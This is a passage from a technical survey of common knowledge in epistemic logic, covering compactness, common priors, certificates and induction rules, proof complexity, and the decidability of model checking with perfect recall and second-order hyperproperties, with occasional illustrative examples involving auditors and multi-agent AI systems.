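Common knowledge itself can fail the condition. Suppose the model contains lines of every length and also a separate state in which p is common knowledge. In that state, A knows p, E p, E^2 p and so on. No finite part of this list implies the rest, because A also knows everything in that part at the far end of a long enough line, where some higher level fails. But if "p is common knowledge" is itself a proposition, A's knowledge of it implies every level. An agent with finite information can therefore have common knowledge if it learns of something that makes p public, such as an announcement, but it could not acquire common knowledge by learning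 the levels one at a time.

### When even the infinite list is not enough

So far, a situation has meant everything that formulas of the logic of K can express, but Kripke models can differ in ways that no such formula can express. For example, we can add to the earlier infinite line a state called *public*, in which p is true and both A and B know that the state is *public*, so p is common knowledge between them. We also add a third agent, D, who cannot tell the numbered states apart. In one model D also considers *public* possible, while in another D has ruled it out.

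Any K-formula that is true in *public* is also true in all numbered states far enough along the line. So D considers the same formulas possible in both models, and in each numbered state the two models agree on every formula. But in the second model D knows that p is not common knowledge between A and B, and in the first D does not know this. (Simon describes a closely related example by Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, based on an email version of the generals' problem.)

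An infinite conjunction of all the levels of A's and B's mutual knowledge would distinguish these two models, but allowing longer sentences does not solve the problem in general. Heifetz (1997) proves in *Infinitary S5‐Epistemic Logic* that, for any chosen limit on the size of infinite conjunctions, some theory in the enlarged language still has more than one model. A model always specifies what the agents know about larger combinations of events than the language can express.

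The ambiguity does not always arise. Simon reports a result of Fagin's that implies the K-formulas completely capture the agents' knowledge if each agent, everywhere in the structure, considers only finitely many situations possible. D does not meet this condition because it considers infinitely many situations possible.

### A shared prior leaves few finite traces

Agents may also have a common prior, meaning that they all started from the same probability distribution before receiving any information and formed their beliefs by updating it. Aumann's theorem that agents cannot "agree to disagree" requires a common prior. If agents have one and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal.

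Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, asks what a common prior implies about beliefs, beliefs about beliefs, and so on up to some finite level N. In models with finitely many states, he finds only one implication: it is common knowledge that if one agent is certain an event does not occur, no other agent gives it any chance. If a model meets this condition, then for every N there is a model with a common prior that has the same beliefs and knowledge up to level N.

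His example has two agents, A and B, and an asset owned by A that is worth either 1 or 2. Neither agent has any information about which. A's prior probability for the low value is 2/3 and B's is 1/3, and all this is common knowledge. A expects the asset to be worth 4/3 and B expects 5/3, so both would prefer to trade at 3/2.

To imitate this with a common prior up to level 2, make four copies of each value, L1 to L4 for low and H1 to H4 for high, all equally likely. Then give the agents different information:

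| Agent | States it cannot tell apart | Probability it gives to the low value |
|---|---|---|
| A | L1, L2, H1 | 2/3 |
| A | L3, L4, H2 | 2/3 |
| A | H3, H4 | 0 |
| B | L1, H1, H2 | 1/3 |
| B | L2, H3, H4 | 1/3 |
| B | L3, L4 | 1 |

If the actual state is L1, A's probability is 2/3 and B's is 1/3, as before. A considers L1, L2 and H1 possible, and B's probability is 1/3 in all of them, so A is certain of B's probability. B is certain of A's for the same reason. The difference appears at the third level. In L2, which A considers possible, B would consider H3 possible, and in H3 A would be sure that the value is high. With 2^N copies of each value, the same construction produces no difference until after level N.

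Suppose an auditor asks two systems for their estimates, for their estimates of each other's estimates, and so on to level 50. If one system gives a claim some chance of being true and the other is certain it is false, they do not have a common prior. If the auditor finds no such mismatch at any level, the answers fit a common prior combined with different information, even if the estimates are far apart. To show that the systems started from different assumptions, the auditor would also need independent evidence about what information each one received.

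The whole infinite hierarchy of beliefs determines whether a common prior exists. In this example, common knowledge of the two estimates, 2/3 and 1/3, would also be enough, since Aumann's theorem would then imply that the priors differ. Lipman concludes that giving up common priors is almost the same as giving up common knowledge. He also warns against treating models as interchangeable just because they agree up to a high level of the hierarchy, since agents may behave very differently in them.

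### One model or all of them

These results bear on using a single Kripke model to represent a group. Artemov objects that some claims true in such a model usually don't follow from the description it represents. Suppose a coin shows heads, Alice knows this, and Bob does not. The natural model has two states, heads and tails, which Alice can tell apart and Bob cannot. In that model, Alice knows that Bob does not know, and Bob knows that Alice knows which side is up. Neither claim follows from the description. Artemov proves that a description has a model in which exactly its consequences are true if and only if the description settles every formula. He thinks most descriptions of what people know don't settle every formula, especially those that specify only a few levels of knowledge or give one agent more information than another.

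His other objection is that using a single model presupposes common knowledge of that model, since whatever the modeller builds into every state becomes common knowledge, as q did for the generals. He proposes reasoning from the description itself and accepting only what holds in every model of it. Suppose the father of the muddy children announces exactly how many of them are muddy. Each child can count the muddy foreheads it sees and work out whether it is muddy too. Each child's condition then becomes common knowledge, whatever the children knew about themselves beforehand, so the argument needs no particular starting model. A description can also be far shorter than its model. For n muddy children, Artemov's formal description grows with the square of n, while the model has 2^n states.

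Artemov himself supplies part of the defence. He proves that the usual rules of the muddy children puzzle, taken as common knowledge and combined with the actual distribution of mud, settle every formula, so the standard model is exact. He also suggests that people often get correct answers from models that specify more than the description does because they avoid using the extra features, much as a geometry student does not rely on a triangle looking equilateral in a diagram.

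The defence is stronger for a system that someone has designed. If the designers can specify every way the system could run and what each component observes, they don't have to guess what an incomplete story means. Knowledge in Halpern and Moses's sense does not require the components to have any view about the model. Artemov's objection then becomes an engineering question about whether the set of runs includes everything that could happen. If it omits a run in which a message arrives late or a component has a different goal, the model may count a fact as common knowledge when the real components could not rule out that it is false.

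## Can a finite proof establish common knowledge?

It can, if it starts from a premise about every state instead of a list of levels. The proof about the generals' attack was of this kind, and two principles are enough to make such proofs formal. The first, the fixed-point axiom, is half of the equation for C:

C p implies E(p and C p).

The second is the induction rule:

from "q implies E(p and q)", infer "q implies C p".

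We can use the axiom to derive each level of C p from C p. The rule lets us derive C p without first deriving those levels, because its premise ensures that p and q hold after each step of every chain.

For this to work, the premise must hold in every state that the chains reach. In state 0 of the line with N = 4, p and E p are both true, so "p implies E p" is true there. But C p is false, because "p implies E p" fails in state 3. *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge* (2026) gives a version of the principle for one agent as a single formula that states this requirement explicitly: if p is true and "p implies K p" is common knowledge, then p is common knowledge. So any assumption such a proof makes about a system must itself be common knowledge.

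### An announcement to two agents

Suppose that before the generals leave for their hills, their commander reads the plan aloud to them in a tent. Let p be "the plan is to attack at dawn", and let q be "the commander has read out to both generals together that the plan is to attack at dawn". The proof has three premises, each true in every state:

1. q implies p. (The commander reads out only the real plan.)
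2. q implies K_A q. (A can see that the commander is addressing them both.)
3. q implies K_B q. (So can B.)

The rest is logic:

4. q implies E q. (From 2 and 3.)
5. q implies (p and q). (From 1.)
6. E q implies E(p and q). (From 5, since each general knows whatever is true in every state, and whatever follows from what he knows.)
7. q implies E(p and q). (From 4 and 6.)
8. q implies C p. (From 7, by the induction rule.)

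If the commander did read out the plan, line 8 gives "everyone knows p" at depth 1,000 as easily as at depth 1.

### Certificates and invariants

By lines 2 and 3, q is a self-evident event, meaning that whenever it occurs, everyone knows that it has. A self-evident event that includes the actual state and implies p is a certificate that p is common knowledge. To check one, we confirm that, in each state of the event, p is true and no agent considers a state outside the event possible, so we never have to follow a chain for more than one step.

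If p is common knowledge, a certificate always exists, because the fixed-point axiom makes C p self-evident. According to Alberucci and Jäger's *About cut elimination for logics of common knowledge*, the axiom makes C p a set of states in which everyone knows both p and that the state is in the set, and the induction rule makes C p the largest such set that a formula can define.

Program verification uses the same method. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at every step, forever, and we want to prove that it never reaches 7. The condition "the counter is even" proves this, because it is true at the start, remains true after every step, and excludes 7. Running the program cannot prove it, because the program never ends. The condition "the counter is not 7" is too weak to use in its place, because it allows the counter to be 5, and the next step would then reach 7. Computer scientists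 call a condition like "the counter is even" an inductive invariant. A self-evident event is also an inductive invariant, where each step goes from a state to another state that some agent considers possible.

Both cases usually require finding a condition stronger than the one to be proved. "The plan is to attack at dawn" could be true without either general knowing it, so it is not self-evident. "The commander has read this out to both of them together" is stronger, and it is self-evident if lines 2 and 3 are right.

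Lewis had the same idea in 1969 but did not formalize it in a logic. On his account, common knowledge of p rests on a shared basis, which is a state of affairs that meets four conditions. First, if the basis holds, everyone has reason to believe that it holds. Second, anyone who has reason to believe that it holds also has reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it. Third, the basis gives everyone reason to believe p. Fourth, people share standards of reasoning and have reason to think they do, so if the basis gives A reason to believe something, A has reason to believe that it gives B reason to believe it too.

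The commander's reading of the plan is a shared basis for p. The formal proof omits the fourth condition from its premises because the logic already includes it. Line 6 assumes that both generals draw every valid conclusion, and because this holds in every state, each also knows that the other does. *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003) argues that game theorists, who formulated common knowledge later and independently, overlooked some of the most valuable features of Lewis's theory.

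The fourth condition can fail in practice. Suppose an operator tells two AI systems, over a channel that both can see, to pause when the load is high. One takes "high" to mean 80 per cent and the other 95. They may have common knowledge that the operator sent this instruction, but the instruction is not a shared basis for any particular threshold.

### Why valid formulas have finite proofs

Because the logic with C is not compact, some conclusions follow from infinitely many premises but have no finite proof from them. Every valid formula, meaning one true in all states of all models, does have a finite proof. *Completeness and Complexity* shows that the usual principles for K, together with the fixed-point axiom, the induction rule and the definition of E, are enough to prove every such formula. The chapter describes this as somewhat surprising for an operator defined by an infinite conjunction,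 and presents it as a sign that the circular definition of common knowledge is the more fundamental one.

To prove this, one shows that any formula without a proof is false in some state of some finite model. Building the model for a given formula requires only finitely many other formulas: its parts, a few closely related formulas, and their negations. For "C p or C r" with two agents, BOK-Project's course text *Knowledge Within a Group* lists 22 of these, in 11 pairs of a formula and its negation. Each state corresponds to a consistent choice of one formula from every pair, so there are at most 2^11 = 2,048 states.

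The hard part of the completeness proof is showing that a state's description includes C p whenever p is true in every state that chains reach from there. Since each description is finite and there are finitely many states, a single formula w can describe all the states from which no chain leads to a state where p is false. No agent's relation leads out of this set, so we can derive "w implies E(p and w)". The induction rule then gives "w implies C p", so the formula w that the proof constructs is a certificate.

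This is consistent with the failure of compactness because the size of the model depends on the formula. A formula that requires more levels without C p needs a longer line of states.

### A rule with finitely many premises

The bound on the size of models also limits how many levels a proof has to consider. *Knowledge Within a Group* includes a student exercise to prove that in a model with n states, E^n p is equivalent to C p. If any chain leads to a state where p is false, the shortest such chain visits no state twice, so it has fewer than n steps.

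Jäger, Kretz and Studer, in *Cut-free common knowledge*, start from a rule with infinitely many premises:

from "r implies E^m p" for every m from 1 upwards, infer "r implies C p".

Their own rule requires these premises only for m from 1 up to

2^(ℓ(C p) + ℓ(r)),

where ℓ is the length of a formula. A basic fact has length 1, as does its negation. The length of a conjunction or disjunction is the sum of the lengths of its parts, and each K adds 1. If f has length l and there are n agents, C f has length l × n + n + 1.

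The rule is sound. If "r implies C p" is not valid, then some model with no more states than the bound contains a state where r is true and C p is false. In that state, E^m p is false for some m within the bound, so one of the premises is not valid either.

With two agents, C p has length 5 and C(p and s) has length 7. Proving that C(p and s) implies C p by this rule would require 2^12 = 4,096 premises, while the induction rule requires only one. Let q be C(p and s). By the fixed-point axiom, q implies E(p and s and q), so q implies E(p and q). From this premise, the induction rule gives that q implies C p.

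The rule does not help an auditor who checks E^m g level by level in a running system, because its premises must be valid but she has found only facts about one state. She could use the rule if she wrote everything she could assume about the system as a single formula r and proved that r implies each level up to the bound.

### The cost of finding a proof

Using the induction rule requires first choosing q, and the formula to be proved may not suggest it. Alberucci and Jäger give an example about belief, which may be false. Suppose A believes p and also believes that s is common belief, while B believes s and also believes that p is common belief. Then "p or s" is common belief. The proof uses the event "at least one of p and s is true, and at least one of them is common belief", which is not part of the original statement. This event is self-evident and implies "p or s", and both agents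 believe it. These conditions are enough for common belief, even if the event is false in the actual state.

Alberucci and Jäger report that their finite system cannot prove this example without the cut rule, which lets a proof use an intermediate formula that need not appear in the conclusion. They doubted that any natural finite system could avoid cuts. The rule of Jäger and colleagues makes such a system possible, though they call it "unusual" because the number of premises depends on the conclusion. Alberucci and Jäger also show that cuts need only use formulas built from a finite list with "and", "or" and negation. The search for a proof is therefore finite, but the number of candidates can be enormous.

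Cyclic proofs offer another way to search. In *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge*, a cyclic proof is a finite tree in which a branch may end by repeating something that appeared earlier on it, provided the loop passes a test that excludes circular reasoning. According to *Cut elimination for propositional cyclic proof systems with fixed-point operators* (2023), the induction hypothesis, here q, does not have to be chosen before searching for a cyclic proof. This suits automated search, but many questions remain open about which cyclic systems are complete without cuts.

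We can also ask how hard it is for an algorithm to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Halpern and Moses (1992), in *A Guide to Completeness and Complexity for Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, give these answers for introspective agents:

| Agents and language | Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable |
|---|---|
| One agent | NP-complete |
| Two or more agents, without C | PSPACE-complete |
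| Two or more agents, with C | EXPTIME-complete |

For one introspective agent, deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but finding one may not be. For several agents without the common knowledge operator C, the problem is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, though it may take exponential time. With C, the problem is EXPTIME-complete and requires exponential time in the worst case. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so deciding validity for several agents is also PSPACE-complete without C and EXPTIME-complete with it. For one introspective agent, deciding validity is co-NP-complete.

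Most computer scientists believe that the first two problems have no fast algorithm, but nobody has proved it. The third has been proved to have none, because some problems solvable in exponential time are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm. So no program can quickly settle every question about common knowledge.

Some valid formulas probably also lack a short proof. A computer can check a proof quickly relative to its length, so if every valid formula with C had a proof of polynomial length, NP would equal EXPTIME, which few people expect. These are worst cases, however, and the proof for the announcement needed only eight lines.

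### One premise for every round

Suppose two AI systems interact over an endless series of rounds, and each may be off by one about which round it is. In round 1, an auditor wants to prove that the systems have common knowledge that an agreement between them is in force. She has a separate assurance for every round n: "If this is round n, the agreement is in force, and each system knows that the true round is at most one away from n." The systems have common knowledge of all these assurances.

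All the assurances together imply the conclusion she wants, but no finite subset of them does. In round 1, A may consider round 2 possible. In round 2, B may consider round 3 possible, and so on. If she uses only the assurances up to round m, a chain of m steps leads to round m + 1, where the agreement may have lapsed. This is the same failure of strong completeness, with rounds in place of levels.

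She can replace the list if the assurances have a common source. If the agreement takes effect in round 1 and nothing that happens at the end of a round can cancel it, by induction it is in force in every round. Since this is true in every state, it is common knowledge, whichever round the systems think it is. But if one operator's decision keeps the agreement in force in round 7, another's does so in round 8, and no rule connects these decisions, there may be no finite substitute for the list.

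A schema is a single pattern with one instance for each round. A finite proof can use only finitely many of these instances, unless the language can express the whole pattern in one sentence, such as "in every round, the agreement is in force". The logic of K (knowledge) and C (common knowledge) cannot express such a sentence without adding either a way to talk about time or quantifiers over rounds. By Wolter's theorem, no finitary system proves every valid formula of this logic once it has quantifiers over individuals. A particular argument about every round may still have a short proof.

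### Groups without a fixed membership

The number of agents can also be unlimited. Halpern and Shore (2018), in *Reasoning About Common Knowledge with Infinitely Many Agents*, consider software agents on the web, whose number nobody knows in advance or can bound. It is often easiest to model such a population as infinite.

If there are infinitely many agents, "everyone knows p" is no longer a finite conjunction, and compactness fails even before we add the common knowledge operator C. The set containing "agent 1 knows p", "agent 2 knows p", and so on for every agent, together with "not everyone knows p", is unsatisfiable. Yet every finite subset is satisfiable, because an agent it doesn't mention may be the one who does not know p. An auditor who interviews the agents one by one can therefore never establish even that everyone knows p from the interviews alone.

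Halpern and Shore nevertheless find complete axiom systems for infinite groups. Their axioms imply that if everyone in a group knows p, then each member knows p. They also imply that everyone in a group knows p if finitely many agents and smaller groups together include all its members, and all those agents and everyone in those smaller groups know p. If the language mentions only one infinite group, this second principle adds nothing, and no axiom allows us to infer that everyone in the group knows p from what individual members know.

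The axioms are still complete because a single formula can mention only finitely many agents and groups. In the simplest case, without conditions such as introspection, Halpern and Shore merge all agents that the formula does not distinguish from one another. This leaves at most 2^|f| agents, where |f| is the length of the formula, and does not affect whether the formula is satisfiable.

The induction rule stays the same, so a certificate can cover members who have not yet joined. Suppose agents can enter a marketplace only through a page that displays its rules, and each agent processes the page on entry. If both conditions hold in every state of the model, the members have common knowledge that they have all received the rules, however many members there are.

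Halpern and Shore also give a decision procedure whose running time is exponential in the length of the formula and does not depend on the number of agents, but it requires answers to questions about group membership. For example, "Everyone in H knows p, but not everyone in G does" is satisfiable exactly when G has a member outside H. If G is the agents that run a certain model and H is the agents that a certain body has certified, using the procedure requires a way to tell whether any uncertified agent runs that model. For introspective agents, the procedure may also need the number of members of G outside H, up to some limit. Any correct procedure must be able to answer such questions, and there may be no algorithm for doing so, even if it is possible to decide which groups any given agent belongs to.

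### Is the event really self-evident?

One might object that a certificate only shifts the problem to establishing its premises. Common knowledge follows almost immediately from lines 2 and 3 of the announcement proof, so the proof depends almost entirely on those two lines. They are also hard to satisfy. Line 2 fails if A heard the commander but is not sure that B was awake, even if B was awake and listening.

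For systems that keep records, line 2 means that A's record is never the same in a case where q occurred and a case where it did not. Suppose an operator sends two AI systems a message stating that both are receiving it. If the operator could have sent the same text to A alone, A cannot tell from its record that this didn't happen, so "both received the message" is not self-evident, even if both did receive it. A digital signature would not help if it established only who wrote the message. A shared log might help if both systems always read it and nothing could appear in one system's copy without appearing in the other's. This leaves open whether unreliable channels can provide anything like such a log.

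The objection is correct that the induction rule cannot supply this premise, but the premise is easier to establish than the conclusion. It is about one agent at a time, so nobody has to work out what A thinks B thinks about A. The channel's designers may be able to establish it from how the channel works. Any successful argument for C p must establish a self-evident event anyway, because C p is self-evident.

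The remaining difficulty is that the premise covers every state the agents might consider possible, including those that never occur. A single possible case in which the message reached only A and A's record was the same would refute line 2.

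## When can an algorithm check common knowledge in a system that runs forever?

A system can run forever and still have only finitely many states, as a traffic light does. If its agents see only the current state and remember nothing, an algorithm can always decide what they commonly know. If they remember everything they have observed, what they know depends on the system's whole history. The number of possible histories is unlimited, and for some claims about common knowledge, no algorithm gives the right answer for every system.

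### Agents without memory

The algorithm takes as input a finite list of states, which of them the system can start in, the transitions between them, and what each agent observes in each one. An agent without memory confuses two states exactly when it observes the same thing in both. To decide whether C p holds in a given state, the algorithm first follows the transitions from the starting states to list every state the system can enter. It then runs the same search as in the generals' model, following chains among the listed states and checking p in each state it reaches.

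Without the first step, the search might follow a chain through a state that never occurs, and the agents would seem to know less than they do. Van der Meyden shows in *Dynamics of Common Knowledge* that for any formula built from K and C, the running time is at most proportional to the size of the system times the length of the formula. For a system of size one million and a formula of length ten, that is on the order of ten million steps, which a computer can do in seconds.

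The model checker MCK instead starts with all the listed states and solves X = E(p and X) by repeated substitution, as Huang and van der Meyden explain in *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*. This single computation finds every state in which C p holds.

Claims about a system that runs forever usually also involve time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has two basic operators: "next", for the following tick of the clock, and "until", for something that stays true until something else becomes true. "Eventually" and "always" are defined using "until". Adding C lets us write that whenever an alarm sounds, it eventually becomes common knowledge that it has sounded. Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden prove in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time* that an algorithm can check any such formula in polynomial space (PSPACE) when the agents have no memory. Checking LTL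 on its own is already PSPACE-complete.

The same bound holds if the agents also know the time. Each agent then considers possible only states that the system could be in at the current tick. The set of possible states at one tick determines the set at the next. A system with m states has at most 2^m such sets, so the sequence of sets must eventually repeat.

### Perfect recall

An agent with perfect recall remembers everything it has observed, and a synchronous agent knows how many ticks have passed. An agent with both properties can confuse two histories only if they have the same length and it observed the same things at every tick in both.

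Van der Meyden gives an example with three states. A sender can send a receiver one message at any time. The channel always delivers the message, either immediately or one second later. In state w the sender has not yet sent the message, in t the message is in transit, and in d it has arrived. The sender sees only whether it has sent the message, and the receiver sees only whether it has arrived. Let p be "the message has arrived".

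Without memory, the sender never knows p, because t and d look the same to it. With memory, it knows p one second after sending, since by then even a delayed message has arrived. But common knowledge depends on all the histories that chains can reach. After four moments there are seven:

wddd – wtdd – wwdd – wwtd – wwwd – wwwt – wwww

Any two neighboring histories in the row look the same to one of the agents. The sender cannot tell wddd from wtdd, because it sent the message at the same time in both. The receiver cannot tell wtdd from wwdd, because the message arrived at the same time in both. The agents alternate like this to the end of the row, where p is false. The row is the line of states again, and it grows by two histories every second. p never becomes common knowledge, although after a minute it is mutual knowledge to depth 118 if the message was sent and arrived as early as possible.

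Each moment has a correct finite model, although no single finite model is correct at every moment. Van der Meyden builds these models one tick at a time. He extends each history by every state that could come next. An agent confuses two extended histories if it confused the shorter ones and its new observations are the same in both. After k ticks, the ordinary search through a finite model can answer every question about what is common knowledge at that time. MCK uses a related method for formulas with C and "next" but no "until". Evaluating such a formula requires looking only a fixed number of ticks ahead.

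### Three results from 1999

Van der Meyden and Shilov determined in 1999 how hard the general problem is for two or more agents with synchronous perfect recall. Shilov and Garanina (2002) restate their results in *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints*:

| Operators in addition to K and "next" | Checking a given finite system |
|---|---|
| C | PSPACE-complete |
| "until" | decidable, but non-elementary |
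| C and "until" | undecidable |

Shilov and Garanina find the same pattern in branching-time logics, which can also express what happens in some or all of the system's possible futures.

"Non-elementary" means that no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the running time for all formulas. To check what A knows, an algorithm can track the set of states that A considers possible. With five states, there are 32 such sets. To check what B knows about A's knowledge, it has to track a set of pairs, each made up of a state and one of A's sets. There are 160 such pairs, so there are 2^160 sets of them, or about 10^48. Each further switch from one agent's knowledge to another's adds another exponential. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) shows that if a formula's K operators alternate between agents at most k deep, the problem is complete for space with k − 1 nested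 exponentials. For k = 1 this is PSPACE. C p implies formulas with alternations of every depth, so this method never finishes for it.

### How a chain of histories can carry out a computation

We can show that C and "until" together are undecidable by building a system in which checking common knowledge would solve the halting problem. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time according to fixed rules. A configuration consists of the tape's contents and the head's position and internal condition, and each configuration has at most one successor. The halting problem is to decide whether a given machine will ever halt if started on an empty tape, and no algorithm can do this for every machine.

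For any such machine, consider a finite system whose runs write out two successive configurations side by side, one cell of each per tick, and then an end marker that both agents see. Because a step of the machine changes only the cells around the head, the system can check that one configuration follows from the other by storing only the last few cells. A run with a mistake enters an error state that both agents see. In an "A-to-B" run, A sees the earlier configuration and B sees the later one, and in a "B-to-A" run the roles are swapped.

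Suppose the machine goes through configurations c0, c1, c2, c3 and so on. In the A-to-B run that writes c0 and c1, B has seen c1 when the end marker appears, and cannot rule out the B-to-A run that writes c1 and c2. In that run, A has seen c2, and cannot rule out the A-to-B run that writes c2 and c3. Each step along the chain of histories is therefore a step of the computation.

The chain can also go backwards, from c1 to another configuration that would have led to c1. This doesn't affect the result, because no configuration has more than one successor, so if any configuration on the chain leads to a halt, all of them do, including c0. So it is common knowledge that no halting configuration has appeared if and only if the machine does not halt on a tape of that length. We can now form the claim that whenever the end marker appears in a run whose earlier configuration is c0, it is common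 knowledge that no halting configuration has appeared. This claim covers tapes of every length, so it is true if and only if the machine never halts. An algorithm that could always check such claims would solve the halting problem.

This also explains why removing either operator makes the problem decidable. Without "until", the formula covers only a fixed number of ticks, and so only tapes up to a fixed length. Without C, nested K operators follow the computation for only a fixed number of steps. With both, time and the chains form the two axes of an infinite grid. Van Benthem and Pacuit (2006) explain the general pattern with the slogan "Trees are Safe", meaning that even a very expressive logic of trees is decidable, but a comparable logic of the grid is not. Shilov, Garanina and Choe note that K with time is decidable because it can be translated into such a logic of trees.

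The undecidability is one-sided. If the machine halts, an algorithm that checks tapes of length 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find the failure of common knowledge. If the machine never halts, that search never ends, and no other method works for every machine.

### Undecidability is not non-compactness

It would be natural to blame the missing algorithm on the failure of compactness, but neither property implies the other:

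| Logic | Compact? | Can an algorithm decide which formulas are valid? |
|---|---|---|
| K | yes | yes |
| K and C | no | yes |
| LTL | no | yes |
| First-order logic | yes | no |

LTL is not compact because the statements "p eventually happens", "p is false now", "p is false at the next tick" and so on cannot all be true together, although any finite set of them can. All three languages in the 1999 results are non-compact, since each contains C or "until", but only one is undecidable.

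Combining C with time does not by itself make validity undecidable. Shilov and Garanina report that validity is EXPTIME-complete, and so decidable, for logics that combine C with branching time, as long as nothing links what the agents know now to what they knew earlier. Perfect recall creates such a link, because an agent that can tell two histories apart can also tell apart everything that follows from them. The encoding of the Turing machine needs perfect recall because the agents must still remember every cell they have seen when the end marker appears.

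### Common knowledge as a set of traces

*Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2023) introduces a logic, Hyper²LTL, that can express common knowledge without an operator for it. Its formulas compare traces, which are infinite sequences of the basic facts that hold during one run. An older logic, HyperLTL, can express individual knowledge. Agent i knows φ on a trace π if φ holds on every trace that i cannot distinguish from π. But a HyperLTL formula mentions only a fixed number of traces, so it cannot follow the arbitrarily long chains of indistinguishable traces that common knowledge depends on.

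Hyper²LTL can also quantify over sets of traces. It defines φ to be common knowledge on π if there is a set X of traces such that:

- π is in X;
- if π′ is in X and some agent cannot tell π′ from π″, then π″ is in X;
- φ holds on every trace in X.

This is the certificate from the previous section, a self-evident event that implies φ, with traces in place of states. If any set X meets the conditions, the smallest set that meets the first two also meets the third. That smallest set consists of π and every trace reachable from π by a chain.

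In the paper's example, every trace starts with letters from a, b and c and continues with d forever. Agent 1 sees only a and d, and agent 2 sees only c and d. So agent 1 confuses b with c, and agent 2 confuses a with b. The actual trace starts with n copies of a. For n = 3, chains reach five traces, shown here without the d's and with a dash for a letter that the agent cannot identify:

| Trace | Agent 1 sees | Agent 2 sees | Is the second letter a? |
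|---|---|---|---|
| a a a | a a a | – – – | yes |
| a a b | a a – | – – – | yes |
| a a c | a a – | – – c | yes |
| a b c | a – – | – – c | no |
| a c c | a – – | – c c | no |

The traces form a line, and at least one agent cannot tell each trace from the next. Agent 1 can identify every a, so only agent 2 confuses the first two traces. It is common knowledge that the first letter is a, but not that the second letter is a, because the line includes "a b c". For n = 100, the line has 199 traces, and the fact that the second letter is a is mutual knowledge to depth 196 but not common knowledge.

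### Approximating the set from below and above

The smallest set X may be infinite, and no algorithm can compute it in every case. Beutner and colleagues therefore built HySO, a tool that approximates X with a subset and a superset, each represented as a finite automaton.

HySO approximates X from below, starting with the empty set. It adds π in the first round, and in each later round adds every trace that some agent confuses with a trace already in the set. Every trace in the set belongs to X, so if φ fails on one of them, φ is not common knowledge. If a round adds no new traces, the set equals X.

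To approximate X from above, a learning algorithm proposes a set that contains π, and HySO checks whether any agent cannot tell a trace inside the set from one outside it. If so, the learner receives this as a counterexample and proposes another set. If not, the set is an inductive invariant and must contain all of X. If φ then holds on every trace in the set, φ is common knowledge. If φ fails on some trace, the set may be too large, and the learner proposes another.

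HySO's answers are correct when it gives them, but it may run forever. In the example with the letters, it confirmed that the first letter is commonly known to be a:

| n | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 19 | 3.81 |
| 100 | 199 | 102.8 |

Beutner and colleagues also tested the muddy children puzzle with two, three and four children. They used HySO to check whether it was common knowledge, after m rounds, which children were muddy. It was if and only if m was at least the number of children. Every check took less than three seconds.

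These systems are tiny, and in the example with the letters the approximation from below was enough. An experiment that isn't about knowledge shows why the approximation from above matters. It starts with a trace that has a single *a* in its first position and nothing afterwards, and neighbouring positions can be swapped repeatedly. The *a* can move arbitrarily far, so adding traces round by round never finishes. HySO learned an invariant that proved in about a second that *a* never occurs more than once.

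### How undecidable is it?

*The Complexity of Second-Order HyperLTL* (Frenkel, Regaud and Zimmermann, 2026) establishes exactly how hard these logics are to check. Checking full Hyper²LTL is as hard as deciding which sentences of third-order arithmetic are true. These sentences can quantify over numbers, sets of numbers, and sets of such sets. In the fixpoint fragment, which HySO uses, formulas can only introduce sets that can be built up round by round, like X. Checking this fragment is as hard as deciding truth in second-order arithmetic, which has quantifiers over numbers and sets of numbers only. Both problems are harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a machine halts after some number of steps. There, a search eventually confirms every "yes". No algorithm could check either logic, even if it could look up the answer to any instance of the halting problem.

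These results are about the hardest formulas in each language. The claim that an LTL property φ is common knowledge on every trace is much easier to refute. If it is false, some finite chain leads to a trace on which φ fails. For any fixed k, HyperLTL can express that a k-step chain of this kind exists, and checking HyperLTL is decidable. An algorithm can therefore refute a false claim by trying k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds such a chain.

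The problem becomes decidable if the system has only finitely many traces. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde (2026), in *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures*, study systems in which every run ends in a state that then repeats forever. The cost, measured in the size of the system, depends on its shape:

| Shape of the system | Fixpoint fragment | Full Hyper²LTL |
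|---|---|---|
| Tree | P-complete | in PSPACE |
| Acyclic graph | EXP-complete | in EXPSPACE |

P-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, while EXP-complete problems require exponential time in the worst case. A tree has only one trace for each end point, so building X takes at most that many rounds. In an acyclic graph, runs can separate and meet again, so 60 states arranged in 30 layers of two, with transitions from every state to both states in the next layer, produce more than a billion runs. Finkbeiner and colleagues had monitoring in mind, where a tool stores the finite runs it has seen so far. For a system that runs forever, a tree or acyclic graph covers the system's behavior only up to some chosen time.

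### Perfect recall without undecidability

Some restrictions make checking feasible even when agents remember everything and the formula may contain both C and "until":

| Restriction | Checking under synchronous perfect recall |
|---|---|
| There is only one agent | PSPACE |
| Agents communicate only by broadcasting to everyone at once | PSPACE |
| Agents never learn | PSPACE |

Engelhardt and colleagues prove the results for one agent and for broadcasting. In both cases they replace the infinitely many histories with a finite system, exponentially larger than the original, that tracks how the agents' knowledge changes. (Systems with only public actions have a similar advantage when the task is to find joint strategies.) *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* proves the result about agents that never learn. Roughly, these agents never rule out a course of events that they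 once considered possible. If they also do not know how much time has passed, nobody yet knows whether checking formulas that contain C is decidable.

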